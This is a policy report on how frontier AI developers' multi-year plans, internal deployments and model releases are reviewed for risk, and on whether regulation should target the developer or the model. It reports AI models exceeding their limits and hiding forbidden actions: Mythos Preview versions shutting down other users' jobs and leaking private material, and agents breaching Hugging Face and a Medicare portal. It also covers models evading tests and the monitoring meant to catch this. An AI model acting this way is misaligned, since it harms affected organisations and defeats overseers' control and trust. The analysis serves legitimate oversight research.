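# Reviewing AI developers' multi-year plans and their individual model releases for risk

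## Developer plans, model releases and the decisions between them

Risk review in AI development means assessing whether something a developer does, or intends to do, could cause severe harm, and whether its precautions are good enough. The developers are the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The harms include help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and loss of control, in which AI systems act outside anyone's authority and people cannot easily stop them.

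A developer takes on such risks when it trains a model, when its own staff start to use it, and when it releases the model to the public. It often commits itself years earlier, when executives decide how much computing power to buy and what the next few generations of models should be able to do. Most risk review has concentrated on the public release. Judging what a review at that point can achieve requires knowing which decisions come before it and how hard each is to reverse.

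### One model from plan to update

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey written by more than 100 experts, divides the development of a general-purpose AI system into six stages: collecting data, pre-training, post-training, building the model into a product, deployment, and monitoring with updates. In practice the stages overlap. A developer makes some of its largest choices before the first stage, when it has yet to collect any data.

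Those choices belong to the multi-year plan, which consists of the developer's intentions for the coming years on capabilities, computing power, its own use of AI, security and safety work. The plan need not exist as a single document, and much of it may never be shared outside the company. Executives and the board can change it. A change costs almost nothing at first but becomes more expensive as the company signs contracts for chips, power and buildings. Developers have announced data-centre investments of hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues. A partial public example of such a plan is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which Anthropic maintains under its policy on catastrophic risks, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The roadmap sets goals for security, alignment (making models act as intended), safeguards and public policy. Anthropic promises to grade its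 progress publicly but does not treat the goals as binding. The roadmap covers only measures against risk, and a reviewer would also want to know which capabilities the company means to build, and when.

The developer then starts the training run. In pre-training, the model learns from enormous amounts of text, images and other data until it has acquired broad general knowledge. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, researchers refine the model, often by reinforcement learning (RL), in which they reward the outputs they want and penalise the others. The research leads choose the data, the model's size and the training method before the run starts. They can, for instance, filter out material on dangerous biology. If they decide to remove it only after the run, they must repeat an expensive run or use "unlearning", a set of techniques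 for suppressing what a model knows, which Bengio and colleagues rate as not yet robust. Post-training is easier to adjust, since developers alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specifications.

A developer loses much less by pausing a training run than by redoing it. In August 2026, OpenAI paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and held back its largest planned run while it gathered evidence from smaller ones, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons: an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability in OpenAI's own rules. eWeek's *OpenAI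 Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased model had reached external systems during internal cyber testing, so the danger was evident well before any launch. In a separate account of its safeguards, OpenAI said that many training and testing jobs would stay paused until it had moved them into more secure environments.

During training, the developer saves intermediate versions of the model, called checkpoints. Researchers test them, decide which one to train further, and decide who may use it in the meantime. This is probably the easiest stage in a model's life at which to turn back, because returning to an earlier checkpoint loses only the training since then. An intermediate version can also behave worse than the model customers eventually get, as happened with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026)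 introduced in April 2026 as the company's most capable model to date. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, a paper from the Institute for Security and Technology that draws on Anthropic's own documents, reports that nearly all the severe incidents with the model involved earlier internal versions. A reviewer who tests only the final version will therefore see less severe behavior than the staff who worked with earlier ones.

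Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it. Managers decide which employees get access and what AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) may do there. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before releasing it. An early version of Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement on 7 April. Delaney and colleagues believe the period of internal use has become shorter since GPT-4, but their evidence is thin, because the three weeks they give for GPT-5 cover only the time outside testers had the model.

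A model used inside the company can often reach things that customers cannot, such as the training infrastructure, the safety tests, and the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Staff may also work with "helpful-only" variants, which lack the usual safety filters. Anthropic ran a new 24-hour alignment review of Mythos Preview before widening its use by internal agents.

Managers can withdraw internal access quickly. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one case, involving a model built for long tasks. While a limited group used the model, the company observed failures that its pre-deployment tests had not captured. It paused access, built new tests from those failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored access for limited use. But withdrawing access does not undo the work a model has already done. Delaney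 and colleagues point to sabotage of research, in which a model or an employee tampers with the data or code for the next model; the damage could compound over time and be difficult to detect. If someone copies the weights, the company permanently loses control of that copy.

At release, executives decide whether outsiders get the model, which outsiders get it, and in what form. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists gradual release, gated access and hosted access among the options. A developer that hosts a model on its own servers can still tighten the filters or take the model down, though doing so loses revenue and annoys customers. If it publishes the weights for download, it cannot recall the copies. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small set of cybersecurity partners and had no plan to make it generally available. It later released a single model in two configurations,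 Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic, 2026).

Afterwards the developer keeps changing the product through further training, new tools and connections to databases. Most of these changes are easy to undo one at a time, and each may look too small to deserve a review. Delaney and colleagues raise this problem for internal models, which go through many short-lived variants. They say small additions can add up to a system notably riskier than the one the company assessed.

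### What reviewers examine and what developers write down

Three kinds of review fit different parts of this sequence.

| Review | What the reviewers examine | What they try to answer | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan review | A multi-year plan | If the developer carries this out, will the risks be acceptable, and what should it change now? | While the main choices are still open |
| Developer-wide review | All the risks the developer is running, whatever it has released | How much risk does the company pose at present? | At regular intervals |
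| Release review | One model with its safeguards | Is it acceptable to offer this model to these users in this form? | Before outside users get the model |

A developer can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. A company may have a sound case for each of its five products and still secure its model weights poorly, or let agents rewrite its training code unmonitored. Developers can also review a single model before they train it or before their staff use it. Such a review examines one model, as a release review does, but informs a different decision.

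A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on how it identifies and manages severe risks, including the point at which it has promised to add protections or to stop. Most frameworks rest on if-then commitments. For example, if tests show that a model can give a novice meaningful help in building a biological weapon, the developer will apply stronger security and monitoring. In Meta's framework, as Bengio and colleagues summarise it, the company will not release a model at the "high" risk level and will stop development at the "critical" level.

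A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. It covers only what the developer found when it examined that model. In the card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic (2026) reports tests on chemical and biological weapons, the automation of AI research and high-stakes misalignment, along with cybersecurity benchmarks. The company concluded that the model did not exceed the capabilities of Mythos Preview and that catastrophic risk from deploying it remained low. Cards can change after publication. In June 2026 Anthropic corrected the summary of its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which had described the alignment risk as "low" where the body used "very low".

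A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system or activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that the method comes from safety-critical industries. Delaney and colleagues hold that a safety case need not be a formal proof, but that it should lay out the reasoning so that others can contest it. A developer can fill a system card with test scores and leave readers to draw the conclusion, but in a safety case it has to state the conclusion and show how the evidence supports it. An argument that a model is safe for fifty vetted security firms to use does not show that it is safe to release for public download, or to run as an agent with access to the developer's own training code.

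Developers publish system cards, but they can send their periodic reports under the new frontier AI laws to regulators privately. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers use both channels to describe the models they run internally. It groups the information into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance.

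### Release as a point of review

Some questions reach a release review too late. Suppose a developer decides in January that AI agents should do most of its research engineering within two years. In spring it chooses security that would stop criminal gangs but probably not a foreign intelligence service. In autumn its researchers train a model that does part of its reasoning in strings of numbers instead of readable text, which Delaney and colleagues cite as making misalignment harder to rule out. Agents based on the model start working in the company's code in December, but the release review doesn't take place until the following February.

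The reviewers can ask for stronger filters, fewer users or a delay, all of which help against misuse by customers. But the company would have to retrain the model to make its reasoning readable. By the time of the review, the weights have been under the weaker protection for months, and the code for the next model already includes the agents' work. Even refusing the release would only keep the model from customers, while the agents would keep working.

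There may also be no release to review. Delaney and colleagues expect companies could become reluctant to sell models that speed up AI research, because competitors would benefit from them. Outsiders would then have little information about these models, since internal deployment produces none of the public signals that a product launch does, as Kwon and Casper's *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out. The paper contrasts this with medicines. Pharmaceutical companies must submit trial protocols and results to the US regulator before and during testing, so officials see a drug long before patients can buy it.

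Release is a very good time to review other questions, because the model exists and reviewers can measure what it does, have experts attack its safeguards and check whether it helps a novice with a dangerous task. A reviewer of a multi-year plan has only forecasts of these results. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold, or which protections it will then need. Review at release can also inform the decision on whether to release the model. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because tests before release could not rule out meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons. This is fair evidence that release review changes what developers do, but weaker evidence that the tests catch everything. Models have become better at distinguishing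 tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities may go unnoticed.

Developers built their early safety frameworks around models. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes that framework as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The capabilities of a particular model triggered this commitment, even during training. GovAI, a research institute on AI governance, counts eleven other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks (*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models and first proposed such policies, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that the policies it compared typically call for tests during training and both before and after deployment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* still focuses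 on models. It applies to those the company has deployed externally and, in some cases, to internal ones where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight. Reports covering a developer as a whole became a practice only in 2026, after Anthropic (2026) rewrote its policy in February and committed to publishing regular Risk Reports across all its deployed models.

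## Evidence that review lags behind development

Review lag is the time between a change that raises risk and the completion of a review that covers it. The change might be staff starting to use a new model, agents getting wider permissions, or a test in which a model could reach the internet. Outsiders have to work out the lag from dates scattered across developers' documents, information from people who test models for the developers and, in one case, a government's own emails, which it released.

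These dates show three kinds of delay. Staff may use a model for weeks before a review addresses the risks of that use. Reviewers may get so little time that they miss what they were looking for. A developer may also discover a problem, or tell the people it affects, long after it happened. A company that gives its testers less time finishes the review sooner, which makes the lag look shorter, but the review doesn't adequately cover dangers that the testers had no time to look for.

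### Internal use before publication

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. During those seven months, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company tested the model, engaged more than 50 outside experts to look for dangers and kept adjusting its safeguards. Delaney and colleagues use the same document to estimate roughly six months of internal use, but their figure also includes safety testing. Much of the gap was therefore a long review that ran alongside internal use, so it would be unfair to treat all of it as delay.

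When OpenAI released GPT-4, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had tested only earlier versions of the model. OpenAI had given ARC, a research group whose evaluation team later became METR, early access to test whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at this, but it could not fine-tune them (train them further for the task). The final version could take in longer texts and in some cases solved problems better. OpenAI acknowledged that ARC would have to test that version, with its own fine-tuning, before anyone could judge this risk reliably.

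Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for 42 days before its announcement in April 2026. This case is more instructive than GPT-4's because Anthropic reviewed the model before staff could use it widely, and later described what the review had missed. The company had let staff use earlier models as soon as tests during training suggested they were ready. This time it kept the model out of its internal agent tools for 24 hours and let only a small group test it. Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. They replayed a week of real staff requests to coding agents, checked whether the model was deliberately underperforming on tests, and tried to get it to steal model weights. They also repeated an automated audit of its behaviour while suppressing its ability to recognise a test.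 They found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and research leadership approved wider use.

Over the following weeks, Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents. When a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation job, it shut down similar jobs belonging to every other user. In another incident, it published internal technical material that a staff member had wanted to keep private. In rare cases it took actions it appeared to recognise as forbidden and then tried to hide them. Anthropic wrote that it had not known how risky these versions were when it first deployed them internally, and that it discovered the most concerning behaviours only when it monitored their use.

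The company gave several reasons. Its automated auditor struggled to imitate the very long working sessions in which the worst behaviour occurred. That behaviour was also rare, so testers would have needed many sessions to find it. A small test group, chosen for safety, could not produce the variety of tasks that the whole staff later set. The 24-hour limit encouraged everyone to concentrate on blatant failures. The Institute for Security and Technology considers the review an important detail that other readers of Anthropic's documents overlooked.

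Whether review lagged here depends on which review one counts. The 24-hour check did not lag, since it ended before general internal use began. But an assessment covering the behaviour staff actually encountered was not public until 7 April. Until then, Anthropic's latest company-wide Risk Report covered no model more capable than Claude Opus 4.6. Publishing this kind of material at release seems to be common practice. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, published with the model in April 2026, has a section on misalignment risks and internal deployment. By then, staff had presumably been using the model for some time.

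### Testing windows

Chivers (2025), in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, relayed an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and quotes a current tester who called the change reckless. Because the report relies on people speaking to a newspaper, it helps to compare it with testing periods for which testers or developers themselves have given dates.

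| Model | Testers | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | An earlier version, one week before release |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5 | 19 biologists hired by OpenAI | 10 days, about 380 hours of work |
| GPT-5 | FAR.AI, a safety research organisation | One week, 80 hours of work |
| Claude Mythos Preview (February 2026) | Anthropic staff | 24 hours, before wider internal use |

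The GPT-4.5 entry comes from a copy of METR's report at Longterm Wiki, and the GPT-5 entries come from OpenAI's system card for that model. These windows are similar in scale to those in the newspaper's account, although three weeks is much longer than "days".

Short tests can still find weaknesses. The 19 biologists looked for jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing requests so that a model ignores its safety training, and reported 46, or about one for every eight hours of work. OpenAI judged that three of the reports contained information of practical use for developing biological weapons, and said that its separate monitoring system would have blocked those three. FAR.AI found several partial weaknesses and one possible way around the whole system, though it badly degraded the model's answers. Before calling ten days enough, a reviewer would want to know whether the biologists were still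 finding new jailbreaks on the tenth day. The average rate does not show this.

METR had three weeks to assess GPT-5 and concluded that it was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, strategically mislead its developers about its abilities, or survive and spread on its own. According to Lucas Sato of METR, OpenAI received an interim report on 1 August 2025, six days before release. But METR noted that if it had found a serious risk, the best time to deal with it would have passed before its testers got access, because these risks apply to use inside the company and to theft of the weights. Solving this problem would have required an assessment before or during training, rather than extra weeks before release.

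Developers can also publish documentation late, which makes their testing hard for outsiders to judge. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model card about three weeks later. The company may well have finished its tests in time and been slow to write them up, but until then people were using the model without being able to read how Google had tested it.

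### Incidents found or disclosed late

Four incidents that became public in 2026 show how long developers took to notice and disclose them. In each, a model reached someone else's computer systems.

| Incident | Stage at which it arose | Event | Developer found out | Those affected found out | Public found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | Internal cyber testing | 9–13 July | 19–20 July | By 16 July, through their own detection | 16 July (the attack); late July (OpenAI's role) |
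| OpenAI agent in an Australian Medicare portal | Internal training or evaluation run | 18 June | By 12 August | 11 September, from an email sent on 10 September | 23 September |
| Anthropic models at three organisations | Misconfigured cyber evaluations | From April | Unclear | Unclear | 30 July |
| Google's Gemini at three companies | Cyber testing | May | Unclear | Unclear | By late September |

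Hugging Face detected an attack by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did. The attack began during what OpenAI describes as internal cybersecurity testing. According to Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype, and Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 agent actions from 9 to 13 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, sets out what each company knew. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that autonomous agents had attacked it. OpenAI got in touch that day without realising that the agents were its own. It identified suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July. It learned that the two investigations concerned the same event on 20 July, when it asked for help with some stolen Hugging Face credentials.

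OpenAI released its account in stages. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) compares what the two companies had published by 29 July. OpenAI presented more at a security conference on 5 August and published a 37-page report on 26 August, 44 days after the last recorded action. On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, another independent research organisation, released a 91-page analysis. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. They could reconstruct the attack but had little opportunity to examine how OpenAI had come to approve the test setup.

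The Medicare case took longer. The portal publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs events from government emails tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had set an internal agent to research medical spending without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent got into the portal on 18 June (19 June in Australia) and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after searching "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

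OpenAI began that search because of the Hugging Face attack, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). OpenAI notified the government 84 days after the breach. It was unaware of the breach for up to 55 of those days and knew about it for at least 29 before telling the agency concerned. The company said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account, but acknowledged that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that it had taken "way too long", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

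Some of the delay was on the Australian side. OpenAI sent its email to a public inbox for cybersecurity tips, and staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, opened it about 36 hours later. After the weekend, they began checking whether the weakness was real. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived, and Albanese made it public on 23 September.

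Much less is known about the other two cases. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) covers Anthropic's disclosure of 30 July, which concerned evaluations going back to April. The oldest of these breaches had not been made public for three to four months. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news report on the Medicare breach, mentions that Google's Gemini had gained access to the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May. It calls this the first known case of its kind, which looks doubtful because Anthropic's evaluations had started to go wrong in April.

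All four incidents arose during developers' in-house training or testing, not customer use, so even a perfect release review might have missed them. GPT-5.6 Sol had just undergone an outside evaluation by METR (2026), which published its results on 26 June, 13 days before the first recorded action against Hugging Face. The evaluation measured what the model could do on a set of software tasks, not how well OpenAI had sealed off its own test environment.

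### How much the cases prove

All these cases became known because something went wrong or because a developer chose to write about it. Nobody outside the companies knows how many internal deployments caused no trouble, or how many reviews finished on time. OpenAI's search through billions of runs shows that a serious breach can go unnoticed for weeks, but also that such breaches may be very rare relative to the amount of agent activity. A company that has never searched its old records will have nothing to disclose and will look better than one that has. The cases can't be used to estimate an average review lag, but they do establish that long delays happened at three leading developers in 2026.

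The incident dates also don't measure when developers review risk. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took 84 days to send Australia a warning, but that delay doesn't establish when OpenAI last assessed what its internal agents could reach, or whether it ever had. A developer might review its test environment carefully in May, overlook one weakness and have an incident in June, while another might report every incident within a day and never review anything in advance. A slow disclosure is better evidence of weak detection, or of reluctance to share unfinished findings, than of a late review.

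The evidence from testing windows is the most open to doubt, because shorter testing may partly reflect better tools. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, said that greater access and improved methods had allowed "a more meaningful evaluation than with past models" of GPT-5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*. The system card partly supports this. METR used an automated monitor to check 789 test runs for signs that the model was holding back, and it could read the model's reasoning in some of its tests. OpenAI also answered METR's questions on matters that no outside test can settle, such as whether training had given the model an incentive to hide its reasoning. ARC had far less information when it examined GPT-4. By June 2026, METR was receiving both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and one without guardrails, along with the model's unedited reasoning.

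The six-month and few-day figures may also measure different things. OpenAI spent the months before GPT-4's release building and testing safeguards, whereas the shorter figures describe the time that particular testers had. A fair comparison would need the hours of work, the level of access and the version tested for each model.

Better tools do not settle whether testing as a whole has become worse, however, because the models have improved too. METR said that its GPT-5 tests lacked rigorous countermeasures against a model intentionally underperforming, and that it would need much stricter methods as models approached dangerous levels of ability. Bengio and colleagues judge that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models exploit loopholes in the tests. The Financial Times report is good evidence that some testers had less time, but Barnes gives a credible reason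 to think that at least one short evaluation was better than its predecessors.

### Where earlier review would help and where monitoring is needed

Some of these delays come from scheduling, and an earlier review could have shortened them. METR's remark about GPT-5 points to assessing a model before or during training, with enough margin that the conclusions should still hold if the model improves somewhat further. METR later used this approach in its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It started from its earlier finding that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to create certain risks, then checked that the new model was such an increment, with no critical change in its architecture, its training incentives or what it could act on. Much of the work was therefore done before the new model reached the reviewers. The earlier conclusion would no longer be supported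 if a model's abilities suddenly jumped beyond the margin.

A review before the first run would probably have helped with the misconfigured evaluations too. Before a test designed to bring out dangerous behaviour starts, someone has to check that it cannot touch real systems. In its report on the Hugging Face case, OpenAI concluded that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the agents' actions as unsafe. If so, the company already had a suitable detector but was not relying on it where these agents were working. A reviewer who had asked beforehand which of the public products' protections also covered internal tests might have found the gap. This judgement is made in hindsight and relies on OpenAI's own account of its guardrails. The company's remedies include tighter network controls, regular security tests of its research systems and closer monitoring of agents.

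Even a well-timed test may miss very rare behaviour. Anthropic reported that earlier versions of Mythos Preview hid forbidden actions in fewer than 0.001% of interactions, or one in 100,000, during internal testing. If a behaviour has probability *p* in each interaction, and the interactions are independent, the chance of not seeing it in *n* interactions is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. At one in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 realistic interactions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Anthropic's monitoring of coding sessions found clear cases at a rate below one in a million, which would raise the number to more than three million. The company's whole alignment assessment produced tens or hundreds of thousands of targeted test transcripts.

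Testers are more likely to catch misbehavior if they design situations that tempt the model to misbehave, provided they think of the right ones. Anthropic plans to rehearse its pre-use tests on earlier versions, run more of them inside the tools that staff use, and repeat the 24-hour check for future models. A developer still has to monitor the model at work to find problems that the tests miss. Monitoring finds a problem only after it has begun, so staff need to keep an agent's permissions narrow enough in its first weeks that any damage can be reversed.

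In the Medicare case, monitoring that raised an alarm during the run could have removed most of the 55 days before OpenAI noticed the breach, but it would not have shortened the 29 days that followed. For that, OpenAI would have needed a rule to warn the owner of an affected system as soon as it had a credible finding and send the full report later, and the government would have needed a contact point that someone was watching.

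## Choosing the developer or the model as the unit of review

A review of any one model would probably have missed the weakness in OpenAI's test environment that let its agents reach Hugging Face. But a reviewer who wants to know whether a model can help a novice build a biological weapon has to test that model. Policy researchers have debated whether the developer or the model should be the main unit, mostly with legislation in mind. Ball and Ramakrishnan make a detailed case for the developer in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published in July 2025.

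### Training compute as a measure of risk

Most attempts to regulate the most capable models start from training compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. This worked reasonably well while developers improved their models mainly by making pre-training runs larger. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that large runs needed scarce chips and energy, which regulators could track. Scaling laws, which relate a training run's inputs to the resulting model's performance, also gave regulators a rough idea of how capable the next model would be.

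Ball and Ramakrishnan use SB 1047, a California bill, as their example. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and a later amendment added that the compute had to cost at least $100 million. They accept that laws often have to use proxies, but think the compute threshold was already failing as one. In September 2024, the month California's governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. The model did significantly better than other leading models, particularly in mathematics and coding.

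OpenAI also released o1-mini, a far smaller version that could outperform many leading models in those two subjects. Ball and Ramakrishnan believe the bill would almost certainly not have covered it. They rely partly on a Microsoft paper that puts o1-mini's size at about 100 billion parameters, a figure they admit could be wrong. A few months later, another small model, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding. These models also do better with more computing power to think about each question, and a count of training compute doesn't include that power.

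How to count compute is also open to dispute. A developer may use one model to generate training data for another, or restart a failed run from a checkpoint, and a law has to say whether that compute counts. If an AI system discovers a more efficient design, a model built on it could be very capable and still fall below the compute threshold. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers could hide much of their work if the rules ignore repeated computations and discarded branches. The omissions could be large. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* uses the stock-market filings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, to show that most of their research compute went on work other than the final run.

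A law could instead name the dangerous property, such as a tendency to deceive people. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that researchers still disagree about how to measure such properties, and that these properties may emerge during training, when they are hardest to detect. A developer would also have a reason not to look for them, because the law would cover it only if it found one.

Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, acknowledge several weaknesses of compute thresholds but still prefer them, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the developer. They point out that when two models use the same amount of computing power to answer a question, the one trained with more compute tends to perform better. They add that most companies would be far enough from the threshold that accounting disputes wouldn't change which side they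 are on. They would use compute to select models for attention, then use capability tests to decide which ones need stricter treatment.

This seems right but incomplete. o1-mini shows that a compute threshold can miss capable models, but training compute is still informative. A fixed threshold will also catch too many models as computing gets cheaper. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, cites Epoch AI's projection of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

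### Risks that come from the company's activities

Ball and Ramakrishnan's better argument, which doesn't depend on compute, is that a reviewer could test every model thoroughly and still miss risks elsewhere in the company. A foreign government might steal a valuable training method from a developer that guards it badly. An employee might sabotage the systems that keep the company's models safe, or executives might quietly abolish a committee that was supposed to check their decisions.

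Models that each look acceptable alone can also be dangerous together. In one of the paper's examples, a developer has a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model that has some of it. Someone with access to both could use the weaker model to give the agent the missing knowledge. Similarly, hundreds of small models working in parallel may do things that none could do alone, even though each used too little compute to cross a legal threshold.

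One argument for reviewing AI developers is based on a comparison with banks. A failure in a bank's processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so American law regulates many financial companies at the level of the firm. It regulates medicines mainly one product at a time, since a manufacturer's later actions rarely make a drug that has left the factory more dangerous. A hosted AI model is like a financial product because the developer can change its filters or connect it to new tools at any time. A model whose weights anyone can download is closer to a medicine, though users can modify it.

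Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, also recommend treating the company as the most important level of analysis. They describe four ways in which an accurate finding about one part can mislead people about the whole:

- The auditor examines the flagship product, while a riskier internal model with wider permissions goes unexamined.
- The developer changes a filter or adds a tool after the audit, so the findings no longer describe the product in use.
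- Each component is safe when tested alone, but the assembled system is not.
- The public product is well protected, while the servers that hold the model weights are not.

Ball and Ramakrishnan are among this paper's many contributors, so it doesn't independently confirm their view. The list also doesn't show how often these errors occur. The first and last errors are easy to believe after the incidents of 2026.

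### What triggers duties and what the duties cover

Ball and Ramakrishnan make two claims, and a reader could accept either without the other. The first is that a property of the company, such as its annual research spending, should trigger a developer's duties. The second is that those duties should cover the company's risky activities as a whole, including security, internal use of models and governance, with duties about particular models as one part.

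The trigger for regulation and the duties that follow don't have to apply to the same unit. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British regulation, suggests a trigger based on a model's training compute, followed by duties on the company to prevent model theft and share information. Ball and Ramakrishnan call a mix of this kind a possible intermediate step. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, several American states have adopted a different mix, which combines a compute threshold for the model with a revenue threshold for its developer. Legislators could also reverse the British proposal by requiring every company above a spending threshold to test each of its releases, while imposing no other duties.

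Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. The sum is illustrative. Including planned spending helps with early review because it could bring a company under the rules before it has trained anything. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at the governor's request, considers when people can first determine whether a developer exceeds a given threshold. A developer can estimate training compute in advance, but it has to build a model before testing it and deploy the model before anyone can measure its effects. An annual budget is usually available earlier than any of these. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect the group of leading companies to change more slowly than the technology does.

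Developer-level reporting also helps with the problem of deciding what counts as a new model. If a rule requires a report for every new model, companies will either report trivial changes or argue that an important change was only an update. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that developers report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies they have found in models they are training, storing or deploying. Between reports, developers would disclose any major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm, whatever the company called it. This is more practical than defining a new model, but someone still has to decide which decisions are major, and a company that wants to avoid a disclosure could dispute that.

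The trigger for review matters mainly to legislators. Someone setting up reviews inside OpenAI or Google DeepMind already knows the company needs them and has to decide what they should cover. The case for including the whole company is strong, and would remain strong even if training compute turned out to be a good proxy.

### Advantages of reviewing one model

A second team can repeat reviewers' tests of a model, and reviewers can compare two models by running the same tests on both. The California report says that outsiders may be able to reproduce a model's risk evaluations, whereas confirming its training compute may require monitoring the developer's computers.

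Assessing a whole company relies much more on documents, interviews and judgement than assessing a model does. Brundage and colleagues know of no explicit outside assessment of a leading AI company's safety culture. They propose four levels of assurance for audits and consider the upper two not yet feasible. One of those two is the level at which auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. A developer-wide review in the near future will therefore have to trust some of what the company reports.

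Responsibility is also clearer with a single model. A release has a date and an executive who approves it. Responsibility for how well the company protects its research may be spread across the security team, the research leads, a cloud provider and the board, each of whom can reasonably say the others are responsible.

Finally, a review of a single model can lead to a clear decision, because executives can refuse to release the model. If reviewers conclude that a whole company is too risky, no single decision follows, and stopping all its work is so drastic that they will probably settle for recommendations. A developer-wide review therefore needs to be tied to something the company can withhold. For example, the board might agree in advance not to start the next large training run until the security team has fixed any serious weakness the reviewers find.

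These advantages hold only for the version that the reviewers tested, so a release review should state which changes would require new tests.

### Small developers and split companies

The California report advises against generic thresholds based on the developer because small companies, such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek, can build influential and potentially risky models. Even Anthropic and OpenAI may look small by headcount, and a threshold on company size could cover large firms from other industries that are only experimenting with AI. That last objection has little force against Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, which counts only spending on developing general-purpose AI, but the objection about small developers is more serious.

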